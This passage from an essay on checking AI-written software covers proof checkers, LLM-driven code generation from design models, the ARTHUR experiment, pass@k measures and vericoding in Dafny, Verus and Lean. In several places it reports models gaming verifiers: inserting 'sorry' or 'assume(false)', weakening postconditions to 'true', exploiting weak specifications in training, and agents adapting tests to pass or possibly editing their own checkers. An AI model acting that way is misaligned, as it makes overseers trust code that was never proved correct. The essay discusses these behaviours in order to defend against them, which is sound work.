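Here ⊖ is 32-bit subtraction, which can wrap around. The producer proves that the result is at least zero. Since a is no more than b, the true difference b − a is at least zero. Since a is positive, the difference is also less than b, so it fits in 32 bits. The computer's answer therefore equals the true difference.

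The third step stops a producer from attaching a valid proof of something else. For the faulty deposit method, the checker would calculate that the proof must establish b ⊕ a ≥ 0 whenever b ≥ 0 and a > 0, where ⊕ is 32-bit addition. That condition is false for the $1 deposit that overdrew an account near the 32-bit limit, so no valid proof exists and the checker rejects the method whatever the producer sends.

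The producer has to find a proof, which can take a long search. The checker only follows the proof's steps, so it can be much smaller and simpler than the tools that wrote the code and the proof. However, the checker does not protect against a weak specification.

### A language model in the generator's place

A language model doesn't fit the rules for qualification, because nobody can list its translation rules for reviewers to check. Testing doesn't replace that check. Pothon describes one accepted approach in which the developer tests the generator on representative designs, so the user doesn't have to repeat those tests on every program. This approach is reasonable only when similar designs go through the same fixed rules.

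Relying on a long record of success would take a very large number of checks. To be 95% confident that fewer than one program in a million was wrong, a company would need about three million programs in a row without an error, on requests like those its customers will make, and a reliable way to check them all. DO-330 also requires a fresh analysis whenever a tool changes, and the companies that make language models replace them often.

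No advance in proof techniques could provide a proof like CompCert's for a language model. The theorem would have to cover every program the model might produce, and it is false because language models sometimes produce wrong ones. People can still use a language model to help build a conventional generator and prove it correct, as Paraskevopoulou (2026) did for one part of a compiler in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*.

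Checking each program avoids both problems. The condition on a validator involves S and C but not the compiler, so it holds whether C came from a template, a programmer or a language model. It doesn't matter if the same request would produce different code tomorrow. When a program fails the check, the language model can try again. Repeated failures take time and money, but they do not weaken the guarantee for a program that passes. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes a project of this kind, in which people define correctness once for a whole class of translation tasks and a machine checks each of the AI's translations against that definition.

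Aviation's rules already allow this arrangement. A poster from MathWorks, the company behind Simulink, shows a qualified tool checking the output of an unqualified generator. The checking tool needs a lower qualification level than a generator would, but people must check any of the standard's requirements for the code that the tool doesn't cover.

The arrangement also requires a formal specification or design, and separation between the generator and its checker. Both requirements are easy to overlook with a language model. Pothon explains that an unqualified tool must not be able to interfere with the tool that checks it. Keeping the two programs apart is usually enough for an ordinary generator, but an AI agent that can edit files might change the checker or the specification, so both must be stored where the agent cannot write.

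### What people still have to trust

A proof checker is sound if it never accepts an invalid proof. When people write proofs by hand, a small flaw in the checker may do no harm for years because nobody runs into it. A language model that keeps trying until the checker accepts something is more likely to find the flaw. The search stops at the first attempt that passes, even if it passes only because of the flaw.

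Coq has had bugs that let it accept proofs of false statements. In 2015 Maxime Dénès and Pierre-Marie Pédrot found that one of its fast calculation routines confused some of the alternatives in any data type with more than 256 of them. Coq could then accept a proof that two different values were equal, and from that contradiction a proof of any statement. Few people would define such a type by hand, but a code generator could easily do so. Coq's developers fixed the bug.

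One defence is to make the checker small enough for people to examine closely. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, reports that Andrew Appel and colleagues tried in 2003 to find out how small a practical checker for proof-carrying code could be. Another defence is to have several checkers. The proof language Lean has a small core that checks every proof, and Lean (2026) lists independent versions of that core written in C++, Rust and Lean itself. An invalid proof that exploits a programming mistake in one version would probably fail in the others, but an invalid proof could still pass them all if the logical rules they share were wrong.

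Coq, the proof checker, is only one part of CompCert's trusted base. Leroy also lists the formal descriptions of C and of the processor's instructions, the unproved parser, assembler and linker, and the tools that turned the compiler into a running program. He worried least about Coq and considered the formal descriptions perhaps the most delicate part. The Csmith results support that judgement, since the wrong code came from the unproved front end and an incomplete description of the processor, not from a false proof.

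Developers can shrink the trusted base over time. In 2021, *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* listed, among the parts of CompCert that users had to trust without a proof, the code that turns a memory copy into machine instructions. Berard and Kreckel describe a version that proves most of this step. Their version also made the parts of Framatome's reactor software that copy input signals run 1.64 times as fast on average.

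Some of the trusted base runs alongside the finished program. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a 2026 post, describes how somebody used the language model Claude to help test a program that had Lean proofs. In 105 million runs, the program's own code produced no memory errors. The tests found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered, one of them in Lean's runtime, the support code that compiled Lean programs share.

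## Language models in place of the code generator

Engineers who build software for aircraft and reactors accept the work of making a precise design model because regulators want evidence that the software is safe. Most other teams have had no such reason to do it. Language models can draft a design model, write the business logic that templates leave out, and produce code for platforms that no generator supports, which may make the work worthwhile for more teams. But language models' output varies, so somebody has to check it each time.

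### Why most programmers kept writing code by hand

The main industry studies of model-driven engineering, a broader name for OMG's approach and its relatives, come from a group at Lancaster University. Whittle, Hutchinson and Rouncefield (2014), in *The State of Practice in Model-Driven Engineering*, surveyed 450 practitioners and interviewed 22 more. They found that the approach might be more widespread than people believed, but that developers rarely generated whole systems with it, using it instead for key parts and writing the rest in other ways.

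In *Model-driven engineering practices in industry*, Hutchinson, Whittle and Rouncefield (2014) combined a large online survey with case studies of four companies. They concluded that success with model-driven engineering appeared to depend more on the organisation than on the technology. Open commitment from the organisation, a clear business purpose and a fit with existing ways of working all mattered.

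An earlier paper, *Empirical assessment of MDE in industry*, reported a twelve-month study based on questionnaires and interviews. Course slides from the University of Waterloo list 22 experts from 17 companies as the interviewees. That number matches the later study's, so the papers probably share some data and shouldn't count as three separate confirmations. The people surveyed also used model-driven engineering, so their answers are poor evidence of why others avoided it.

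Ayoughi, Dewar and colleagues (2026) write in *DSL or Code?* that, outside industries that must certify their software, many organisations thought design models cost more to build and maintain than they were worth. Calamo, Mecella and Snoeck (2026) write in *Is there a future for models in the LLM era?* that turning a client's wishes into a good design model is very hard and that fewer and fewer professionals can do it.

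Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, worked on several model-driven projects early in her career. In *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (2025), she writes that the approach never took off for business applications because it "sits at an awkward abstraction level" and adds too much overhead and too many constraints. A design model detailed enough to produce a working screen can take nearly as much effort as writing the code, and it gives the programmer less freedom.

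The tools also had limits, since templates leave the business logic for programmers to write. In an example from *A Hybrid Approach for EMF Code Generation* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the generated method that should calculate an employee's long-service bonus only raises an error. In *LLMs as Code Generators for Model-Driven Development*, Cheon points out that the makers of code generators must keep updating them for new programming languages and frameworks, which is slow and error-prone.

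A language model can help with most of these. It can write a bonus calculation, target a framework that has no template, and turn a page of English into a draft design model within minutes. However, it cannot determine what bonus the company intends to pay if nobody has written that down, and somebody still has to judge whether the draft is right. If Hutchinson and colleagues are correct about organisations, faster drafts alone won't bring design models into wide use.

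### AI drafts the design model and fixed rules write the code

The most cautious arrangement keeps the conventional code generator. *Vibe-driven model-based engineering* (Cabot, 2026) proposes that an AI agent draft the design model, a person review and correct it, and a rule-based generator then produce the code. The name comes from "vibe coding", in which people describe what they want in ordinary language and let AI write the program.

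For the bank account, a language model would read the bank's written rules and draft the table of states and events. A designer would correct the table and run the model checker, which would find the missing guard on the frozen account's fee whether a person or an AI had left it out. A template would then generate the Java code. Only the draft would vary from one attempt to the next, and the designer and the model checker would check it before the template used it.

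Cabot is too optimistic in claiming that code produced this way doesn't need testing. The argument is that a correct design model yields correct code as long as the templates work. Many projects reuse the same templates, so their makers can justify testing them exhaustively and even having them certified. But the bank's template would have passed any number of tests with ordinary balances and still overdrawn an account with a balance near the 32-bit limit. Even engineers who use a qualified generator for aircraft software test the finished program on the real hardware.

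The proposal also depends on people being able to read the draft. Cabot wants more people to learn modelling, but accepts that some users will instead judge a design model from an explanation or a prototype. That is a much weaker check. A bank manager who sees that a prototype blocks an excessive withdrawal has learned nothing about how it handles fees on frozen accounts. Cabot also suggests storing a confidence score with each element that an AI proposes, and a record of who proposed and approved each change. The scores would at least direct reviewers to the doubtful parts.

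Cabot reports no measurements. The closest evidence comes from Ayoughi and colleagues at Kinaxis, which sells supply-chain planning software. They compared two ways for a language model to formalise a written problem: in AMPL, an optimisation language that looks much like ordinary algebra, or as a Python program. A typical problem was to decide how much of each product to make from limited stock and a limited budget. A conventional program called a solver then calculated the answer, which the researchers compared with the known correct answer.

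The study used 60 published problems and six real ones from Kinaxis. Each problem was run five times with every combination of four language models and eight variants of the procedure, which produced a total of 10,560 AMPL specifications and Python programs. In the best AMPL variant, the language model first sorted the description into goals, known quantities, decisions and constraints. It then wrote the specification and, if the solver reported an error, tried again up to five times.

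Two language models from 2025 that reason before answering wrote AMPL specifications for the published problems, and 94.7% of these ran, compared with 79.8% of the Python programs the models wrote by the same procedure. For the Kinaxis problems, both figures were 80%. Much of the gap on the published problems came from the sorting step, which made the Python programs worse. Without it, about 94% of them ran, and they gave exact answers slightly more often than the best AMPL variant did. The researchers had worried that language models would do badly in AMPL because they were trained on far less of it than of Python, but they found no statistically significant advantage in correctness for Python.

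Of the AMPL specifications that ran, only 65% of those for the published problems and 79% of those for the Kinaxis problems gave the exact answer. The retries could not fix the others, because they started only when the solver reported an error. For example, if a specification leaves out the budget limit, the solver finds the best production plan for a company with unlimited money and reports no error. The researchers caught such mistakes because they already had the answers, which a planner with a new problem would not have. Newer language models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but the remaining ones would be just as hard to notice.

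A tool can also stop a language model from writing anything that a modelling language's metamodel forbids. This keeps the draft well formed, but it cannot catch a missing guard.

### A language model writes the code from the design model

When no code generator covers the job, Cabot allows for using a language model to turn the design model into code. People still review the design model.

Cheon tried this on a working Sudoku app. Given UML class diagrams, written as text, and about 450 lines of OCL constraints, the language model GPT-4o wrote replacements for every part of the app except its user interface. The generated code had 517 lines, compared with 575 in the handwritten version, and fitted into the app after minor corrections.

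GPT-4o turned invariants and preconditions into assertions, which are checks that stop the program if a condition is false. For postconditions, it wrote code intended to achieve them but added no check that the code did so. Flutter, the framework Cheon used, normally ignores assertions in the version of an app that customers install. If the bank's withdrawal method relied on an assertion to refuse large amounts, it would refuse them during development but pay them out in the released app.

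Cheon deliberately left the "undo" operation in the design incomplete, specifying only that the list of past moves becomes one entry shorter. A method that deleted the last entry and left the board unchanged would have satisfied this, but GPT-4o wrote a complete undo function. The result was sensible, but it hid the gap in the specification. A conventional generator would have produced an empty method, and somebody would have noticed the omission. With a language model, a weak specification can look adequate until the model fills a gap incorrectly.

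He and colleagues gave the language model less to do. In their system, iEcoreGen, templates print the classes, fields and routine methods, and a language model fills in only the methods that the templates leave empty. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the written requirement and the class diagram, and describes what each operation should do, including its preconditions and postconditions.
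2. A conventional generator prints the Java code and places each description above its empty method as a comment.
3. The language model writes the missing methods. The tool copies these into the original file, along with any helper methods they need, and leaves the rest alone.
4. A compiler checks the result, and the language model corrects any errors it reports.

The researchers tested the system on 20 small tasks with five language models. With the best, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, 75% of the programs passed all their tests. When the same language model wrote the whole program from the written requirement, 47% passed. Adding the class diagram and a chance to correct compiler errors raised this to 58%. All five language models did better with the templates.

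With the templates but without the first step, which describes each operation, the share fell to 32%, below the result for the language model working alone from the requirement. The descriptions help a language model write code, but a verifier cannot use them as a specification because their preconditions and postconditions are in ordinary language. A language model wrote these conditions, and no tool checked the code against them.

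He and colleagues also examined 145 errors, nearly all of which appeared only when the programs ran. In 43% of them, the code left out part of the requirement. One program was supposed to let an airline publish a flight but never added the flight to the airline's list. Language models also wrote the test code, from test cases that people had described in English. The researchers checked every failed test for mistakes in the test itself, but this review would have missed any test that wrongly passed.

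### The ARTHUR experiment

Calamo and colleagues tested a larger change, in which AI agents rewrite an entire application. Their system, ARTHUR, starts from a Java program that a conventional generator, the Merlin Prototyper, produces from class diagrams and state machines. The program works, but it has an old style of user interface and no business logic. ARTHUR's agents turn it into a web application built with current frameworks, Spring Boot and React.

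Merlin comes with a tool that derives tests from the design model. These tests check, for example, that an object can make every transition in its state machine and refuses events that its current state doesn't allow. Programs generated by Merlin always pass all these tests, so the question was how many they would still pass after being rewritten.

The researchers used eight teaching cases, which appear to include a bank, an insurer and a petrol station. University teachers had refined the cases over more than ten years with over 100 students a year, so the written descriptions and design models were unusually clear. ARTHUR rewrote each system once in each of three runs:

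| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, besides the written description | Merlin's Java code | Merlin's Java code | Design model |
| Language model that wrote the code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2.5 |
| Tests passed | 821 of 825 (99.5%) | 814 of 1,238 (65.8%) | 1,050 of 1,090 (96.3%) |
| Applications that passed every test | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Total cost | $119 | $62 | $37 |
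| Total time | 9.7 hours | 9.1 hours | 6.3 hours |

The experiment varied both the input and the language model, so only some comparisons between runs isolate the effect of one change. Between Runs 1 and 2, the researchers replaced Claude with the cheaper Kimi for writing code, and the share of tests passed fell by a third. Between Runs 2 and 3, they kept Kimi but replaced Merlin's code with the design model as the input, and the share rose almost to its Run 1 level. A difference between Runs 1 and 3 could come from either change. The researchers never gave Claude the design model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a stronger language model would benefit from it.

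Calamo and colleagues think Kimi did better with the design model because the file lists every state, event and method plainly, while in Merlin's code the same information is spread through a large program. This is plausible, and it supports having people check a short design instead of long code. But the file also names exactly the things the tests examine, so the tests may overstate how much this kind of input helps.

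The percentages are less exact than they look, because an AI agent adapted the tests to each new application and the number of tests changed from run to run. The bank had 91 tests in Run 1, 64 in Run 2 and 57 in Run 3. If the agent dropped a difficult test, the pass rate would go up. Run 2's pass rate includes 120 skipped tests as not passed, and would be about 73% without them. When too many tests failed, ARTHUR repaired the code and reran the tests, and the researchers reported only the final results. They acknowledge that the agents may have fitted the code to particular tests.

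Run 3 passed far more tests than Run 2 but produced no more applications without a failure. In Run 2, three systems accounted for most of the failures. In Run 3, the petrol station system had 28 failures, and four others had between two and six each. A program that passes 99% of its tests can still contain a serious error, such as a wrong transition that overdraws an account.

The agents had the most trouble with multiplicities and sequences of transitions. A multiplicity limits how many objects can be linked; for example, each account may have one or two holders. Across all three runs, the applications passed 79% of the tests for multiplicities and 80% of those for pairs of consecutive transitions, but 99% of those for inheritance between classes. Most of the failures came from Run 2, so these figures mainly describe Kimi working from Merlin's code. They are still worrying, because the first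 mistake in the bank's design was in such a pair of transitions, freeze and then chargeFee.

### One success in several attempts, or success every time

Researchers often summarise the reliability of a language model with two measures. The first, pass@k, estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task is correct. The second, pass^k, estimates the chance that all k are. If c of n attempts passed, then:

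pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = (c / n)^k

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. In Run 1, five of the eight applications passed every test, so n = 8 and c = 5. For k = 3, there are C(8, 3) = 56 ways to choose three applications. Only one of them consists entirely of failures, since there were exactly three failures. Therefore:

pass@3 = 1 − 1/56 ≈ 98.2%

pass^3 = (5/8)³ ≈ 24.4%

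The same results look either nearly perfect or rather poor. For k = 5, pass^k drops to 9.5% for Run 1 and 0.7% for each of the other runs.

The formulas behind the ARTHUR figures are meant for repeated attempts at one task, but ARTHUR attempted each system only once per run, and Calamo and colleagues treated the eight systems as eight attempts. Their 98.2% is therefore the chance that three systems picked at random include at least one success. It doesn't measure a company's chance of getting a correct version by having ARTHUR rewrite the same insurance system three times. He and colleagues used pass@k as intended, with five attempts at each task. Their best pass@3 was 89%, compared with 65% to 75% for the same language model without templates.

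The better measure depends on how well someone can check the results. If a sound verifier checks every attempt against a faithful specification, the bank needs only one success, and a high pass@k means it won't wait long. If nobody can tell a good attempt from a bad one, the bank has to use whatever it gets. A team that has a language model rewrite the program after every design change then needs every rewrite to succeed, so pass^k is the better guide.

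In all these experiments, a program counted as correct if it passed its tests, matched a known answer or worked in an existing app, but nobody proved that the generated code met its design model.

### Specifications written in prose

Many programmers who use AI have adopted a third arrangement, called spec-driven development. They write a document describing what the software should do before a language model writes the code, and they treat the document as the main reference. Böckeler distinguishes three degrees of commitment. Some teams write the document for one task and then discard it. Others keep it and update it as the feature changes. The most ambitious edit only the document, which is very close to what OMG had in mind in 2001.

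The documents are mostly in ordinary language, so they are detailed requirements rather than specifications that a machine can check. A typical entry might read: "Given an open account with $100, when the customer asks to withdraw $150, then the request is refused." A programmer can turn this into a test, but the test covers only one case.

Böckeler tried three tools in September 2025. Amazon's Kiro leads the user through a requirements document, a design and a list of tasks. When she asked it to fix a small bug, it produced four "user stories" with 16 acceptance criteria. GitHub's Spec Kit adds a "constitution" of principles that should apply to every change, and checklists for each step. A language model interprets the checklists, so nothing guarantees that it will follow them. In one trial, an agent treated notes describing existing classes as new instructions and wrote the classes again.

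The third tool, Tessl, went furthest toward having people edit only the documents. In the version Böckeler tried, each document corresponded to one code file, which carried a do-not-edit comment. She generated code several times from the same document and got different results. The results became more repeatable when she made the document more specific, but doing so reminded her how hard it is to write a complete and unambiguous specification.

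These documents are supposed to spare people from reading code, but Böckeler found Spec Kit's so long and repetitive that she would "rather review code than all these markdown files". This was one engineer's trial of early tools, which have had more than a year to improve. Length is still a danger, because a page of conditions that people read carefully is a better safeguard than forty pages that they skim.

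### Böckeler's objection and the modelling researchers' reply

Böckeler suspects that the more ambitious forms of spec-driven development could combine the faults of model-driven development and language models: "Inflexibility and non-determinism". They would be inflexible because every change would have to go through a document, even when editing the code would be quicker, and unpredictable because they rely on a language model. Teams would also lose the tool support that made the old restrictions worthwhile. Older design models had a fixed structure, so tools could help people make them valid, complete and consistent, which no tool can do as reliably for prose.

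Cabot cites Böckeler's article and agrees that spec-driven development can learn much from model-driven engineering. Cabot proposes replacing the prose document with a design model. Modelling tools can then check the model's structure, and AI agents can use the same tools while drafting it. A team can also choose the method that suits each stage of a project. For example, it might generate the core of a system by fixed rules and let a language model style the screens, or use quick AI-written prototypes to find out what people want before building a careful design model.

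This addresses the complaint about inflexibility fairly well, because a language model makes design models easier to write and change. It addresses the complaint about unpredictability only where a conventional generator writes the code. When a language model writes the code, the output varies even if the design model is perfect, as ARTHUR's results show. The improvement between Runs 2 and 3 supports giving language models a design model, but five of the eight applications still failed at least one test.

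Switching between methods also makes it possible again for code to drift from its design, for example if a language model changes a guard while restyling a screen. Cabot suggests giving agents written instructions not to modify code that a rule-based generator produced. Böckeler repeatedly saw agents ignore instructions, so file permissions would be safer.

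## AI-written code with a proof against a fixed specification

Tests missed some of the mistakes that language models made when they wrote code from a design model. A stricter approach also requires a proof that the code meets a formal specification. People write the specification, the AI writes the code and the proof, and a verifier accepts or rejects the result.

Anthropic and Theorem, the company behind lf-lean, gave the largest demonstration so far in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Just over a year earlier, most language models had failed most short exercises of this kind in two of the three languages researchers tried.

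### The withdrawal function in Dafny

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. The specification sits directly above the code, with preconditions after the word "requires" and postconditions after "ensures". A withdrawal from the bank account could look like this:

```
method Withdraw(balance: int, amount: int) returns (paid: int, rest: int)
  requires balance >= 0 && amount > 0
  ensures  paid == (if amount <= balance then amount else 0)
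  ensures  rest == balance - paid
  ensures  rest >= 0
{
  if amount <= balance { paid := amount; }
  else { paid := 0; }
  rest := balance - paid;
}
```

People write the first five lines, and the AI writes the part between the braces. The first postcondition requires the method to pay any amount the balance covers, which rules out a program that refuses every withdrawal. The last postcondition is the bank's rule against overdrafts.

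The verifier checks the code by working backwards from the postconditions and calculating what must be true before each line. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) traces such logical methods to Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra in the 1960s. This example needs only two rules. Before a line that sets x to some expression, the condition required after it must hold with that expression in place of x. Before an "if", the condition for the first branch must hold whenever the test is true, and the condition for the second whenever it is false.

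Write b for the balance, a for the amount, p for the sum paid and r for the rest. The calculation has four steps:

1. The last line sets r to b − p. Putting b − p in place of r turns the second postcondition into b − p = b − p, which is always true, and the third into b − p ≥ 0.
2. If a ≤ b, the code sets p to a. The first postcondition becomes a = a, which is also true, so only b − a ≥ 0 remains.
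3. If a > b, the code sets p to 0. The first postcondition becomes 0 = 0, and only b ≥ 0 remains.
4. The precondition allows the verifier to assume that b ≥ 0 and a > 0.

The verifier therefore has to prove two statements, called verification conditions:

b ≥ 0 and a > 0 and a ≤ b ⇒ b − a ≥ 0

b ≥ 0 and a > 0 and a > b ⇒ b ≥ 0

Subtracting a from both sides of a ≤ b proves the first. The second is true because b ≥ 0 is one of its assumptions.

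Dafny gives such conditions to a solver, a program that searches for values that would make a condition false. If the solver can show that there are none, the condition is proved. Now suppose the AI had written the version that drops the cents, with the test "amount / 100 <= balance / 100". Dividing whole numbers discards the remainder, so this compares only the dollars. The condition for the first branch becomes:

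b ≥ 0 and a > 0 and ⌊a/100⌋ ≤ ⌊b/100⌋ ⇒ b − a ≥ 0

The brackets mean rounding down. This condition is false when b = 0 and a = 1, because both sides of the comparison round down to zero but b − a is −1. The faulty method would pay one cent from an empty account. Dafny rejects the method and reports the postcondition it could not prove.

A rejection doesn't always mean that the code is wrong, because the solver sometimes fails to prove a true condition. For a loop, the author also has to supply a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and stays true after each one. If a method processes a list of withdrawals one after another, the verifier cannot work backwards through every pass when the list's length is unknown. The invariant "rest >= 0" would be enough to prove that no list of requests can overdraw the account. For a sorting or searching algorithm, the right invariant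 can be much harder to find than the code.

### Verus, Lean and Rocq

Verus adds the same kind of specification to programs in Rust, a language for fast, low-level software. Rust's ordinary integers have a fixed size, so Verus also requires a proof that no sum exceeds the limit. It would have rejected the bank's faulty deposit method, whose total could wrap around and become negative. Dafny's "int" has no upper limit, which makes programs easier to prove correct but makes their arithmetic less like the machine's.

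Lean and Rocq are proof assistants, in which the author writes the argument as a series of steps and a small core program called the kernel checks each one. The steps can call on automatic procedures, so proving the withdrawal conditions above would take about a line. Tan describes a trade-off between the two kinds of tool, in which more automation makes proofs quicker to write but limits what they can express.

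Until recently, people did nearly all of this work. According to Tan, published projects often contain three to ten lines of proof per line of code, and large ones have taken experts years. As a result, people have mostly verified small, critical components such as compilers, encryption code and operating system kernels.

### Writing, checking and repairing

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, use the word "vericoding" for having a language model write code and proof from a formal specification. Their procedure is typical:

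1. A tool gives the language model a file that contains the specification, with gaps for the code and the proof.
2. The language model fills the gaps.
3. The tool searches the new text for known ways to cheat.
4. The tool puts the text into the original file and runs the verifier.
5. If either check fails, the language model receives the error messages and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

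For the withdrawal method, the first attempt might compare only the dollars. The verifier's message would identify the failed postcondition, and the language model could correct the comparison on the second. The model may change the code as well as the proof, so it can replace a clever algorithm with a simpler one that is easier to prove correct.

The third step is necessary because verification languages let people leave a proof unfinished. In Lean, the word "sorry" stands in for a missing proof. In Verus, "assume(false)" makes the verifier accept a contradiction, which lets it prove any statement, including that the faulty withdrawal method is correct. Language models also tried to replace a difficult postcondition with "true". Bursuc and colleagues blocked such changes to the specification. They also watched for models opening a comment in one gap and closing it in another, which would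 make the verifier ignore the specification in between, but none did.

### Success rates

Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much AI proof-writing had improved by 2026. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude wrote the whole proof in Lean in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines, over five times as many as Lean's main library of mathematics, and took about six billion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model produces. One researcher gave occasional instructions, such as which theorem to finish next. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an earlier trial in which Claude could complete many complex steps alone but needed a person to guide it through the whole project.

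Claude's first attempts at the theorem failed because dozens of agents lost track of the work. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that kept a shared map of which theorems depended on which and stored the statements separately from the proofs. Anthropic used a tool to confirm that the theorem Claude had proved matched the statement in Lean's library and that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. A company that receives AI-written software likewise needs to check that the specification is still the original one and that the AI has not assumed what it was supposed to prove.

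This was mathematics, and Claude had a published proof to follow. Most programs have no written argument for why they are correct. Software benchmarks therefore measure a somewhat different skill, though the best-known results come from older language models.

Bursuc and colleagues assembled 12,504 specifications in September 2025, of which 10,868 passed their quality checks. One task is to add two binary numbers stored as lists of digits. The precondition requires that both lists contain only zeros and ones. The postcondition requires that the result also contain only zeros and ones, and that its value equal the sum of the two inputs' values. Most tasks required a single function, and solutions were typically shorter than 100 lines.

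The headline success rates were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. They count a task as solved if at least one of nine language models solved it, so a single model would have done noticeably worse. They also exclude 4,006 Lean tasks with weaker specifications, which the researchers reported separately.

The tasks differed between languages, so the gap could have reflected harder exercises in Lean. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AlgoVeri*, removed this problem by setting the same 77 classical algorithms in all three languages. The order stayed the same:

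| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues, at least one of nine language models | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |
| Bursuc and colleagues, best single language model | 67.5% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |

Zhao and colleagues found that language models could concentrate on the algorithm's logic in Dafny, but kept getting stuck on syntax and semantic errors in Verus and Lean. Repairs helped some models much more than others. They tripled Gemini 3's success rate in Dafny, but GPT-OSS, a model from OpenAI, soon stopped improving.

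The models in the 2025 benchmark had more trouble with the proofs, such as finding the right loop invariants, than with writing the code. Longer solutions failed more often, but the length of the specification did not predict difficulty well. In a smaller test on one set of tasks, adding an English description of the task made no significant difference, apparently because the formal specification already contained what the models needed.

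A separate set of 782 Dafny programs came with the code written and only the proof hints missing. On this set, the best result rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% with Claude Opus 4.1, released in 2025.

Tan tried two ways to improve the results. The first was to train a language model to write Dafny by rewarding it whenever the verifier accepted its program. After Tan removed tasks with weak specifications, which the model had learned to exploit, training raised the success rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. The second left the language model unchanged and improved its search for proofs in Lean by splitting each proof into smaller goals and revising the ones that failed. On a pilot set, this raised the success rate from 46.2% to 69.2%. Results were weak, however, on tasks from a real encryption library, where a proof depends on definitions and theorems spread through the whole project. That limit mattered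 in early 2026, but by October Claude was proving dozens of properties of real libraries.

### Fuzz tests turned into theorems

Anthropic and Theorem started with software that people already use. Google's OSS-Fuzz project tests open-source libraries by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of random or altered inputs and watching for crashes. The entry points are small test programs that programmers have written for each library. They pass the input to some part of the library, such as the function that opens a file.

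A fuzz test already contains a specification, although it checks only one input at a time. It passes if the program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The researchers kept this condition and extended it to all inputs up to a limit. For a compiled test program P, the theorem is roughly:

for every input x smaller than 64 MB, P run on x exits normally

The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try more than a negligible share of them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved theorems of this kind for 239 entry points in the 123 libraries in a few weeks. Rocq's kernel checked the proofs.

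OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report on the project, gives a total of about 180 million lines of proof. A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or more than 30 per instruction. By comparison, Georges Gonthier's Rocq proof of the four-colour theorem, which *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes as a landmark, has about 60,000 lines. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) gives a much higher figure of a billion lines for the Anthropic project, perhaps because the lines were counted differently. Either total is too long for anyone to read, but no one needs to read the proofs as long as the kernel is sound and the theorem is the right one.

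Claude worked on the compiled instructions rather than the source code, so the libraries' programmers did not have to rewrite anything in Dafny or Verus. The compiler is also no longer part of the trusted base, because any mistake it made would be in the instructions that Claude had to prove safe. However, the proof covers only one compiled program. It does not apply if someone compiles the same library with different settings or for a different processor.

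Trying to prove that a program never crashes is also a good way to find bugs that can crash it. Claude had to show that every instruction that reads or writes memory uses an address within bounds. Where the bounds check was missing or wrong, the proof failed, just as the withdrawal proof failed when the code ignored the cents. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One of them, in the XML library libexpat, let certain inputs overflow a buffer, a fault that attackers can often exploit. Anthropic writes that some of the bugs had gone undetected for years.

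Anthropic is publishing the proofs for targets that needed no code changes, along with specifications for other targets that Claude could not prove, so the 239 entry points are not a success rate. Where Claude fixed a bug first, the theorem applies to the repaired library, and users are protected only after they install the repair.

The guarantee has other limits. The theorem describes a program compiled for RISC-V, a family of processors much less common in phones and laptops than those from ARM and Intel. It assumes a single thread, a fixed amount of memory, no libraries loaded while the program runs, and a version of Linux that behaves as the researchers' formal description specifies. It also covers only the functions that the entry point reaches. The theorem would not apply to an application that calls the same library from several threads at once, or that calls a function no fuzz test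 uses.

Exiting normally is also a modest requirement, since an image library that returned a blank picture for every file would meet it. The project went further for one piece of existing code. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows RFC 1950, the published description of the zlib format. This rules out many wrong results as well as crashes. But RFC 1950 is written in English, so the guarantee also depends on whether the formal version has the same meaning.

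### A Python interpreter written to be proved

In the same project, Claude wrote a new interpreter in Rust for part of the Python language and used Verus to prove that it follows a formal description of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves.

Writing a program and proving that it meets a fixed specification is closer to what most companies would want from AI-written software than proving something about existing code. It is also easier in one respect, because Claude can choose a structure that suits the proof. When Claude proves something about libexpat, it has to work with the code as written, including old shortcuts that are safe for reasons nobody recorded. But a proof about an existing library protects the people who already use it, while people have to be persuaded to switch to a new interpreter.

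The specification was harder, because Python's official reference describes most of the language's behaviour in English. A proof can show that the interpreter follows the formal description, but not that the description matches Python. The researchers therefore ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated Python programs in both interpreters, OpenNET reports. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the other 850 or so programs were all known edge cases.

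Amazon also combines proof with testing for Cedar, its language for rules about who may access what. According to Tan, Amazon's engineers test the Rust program that customers use against a specification written in Lean.

### Short specifications for large programs

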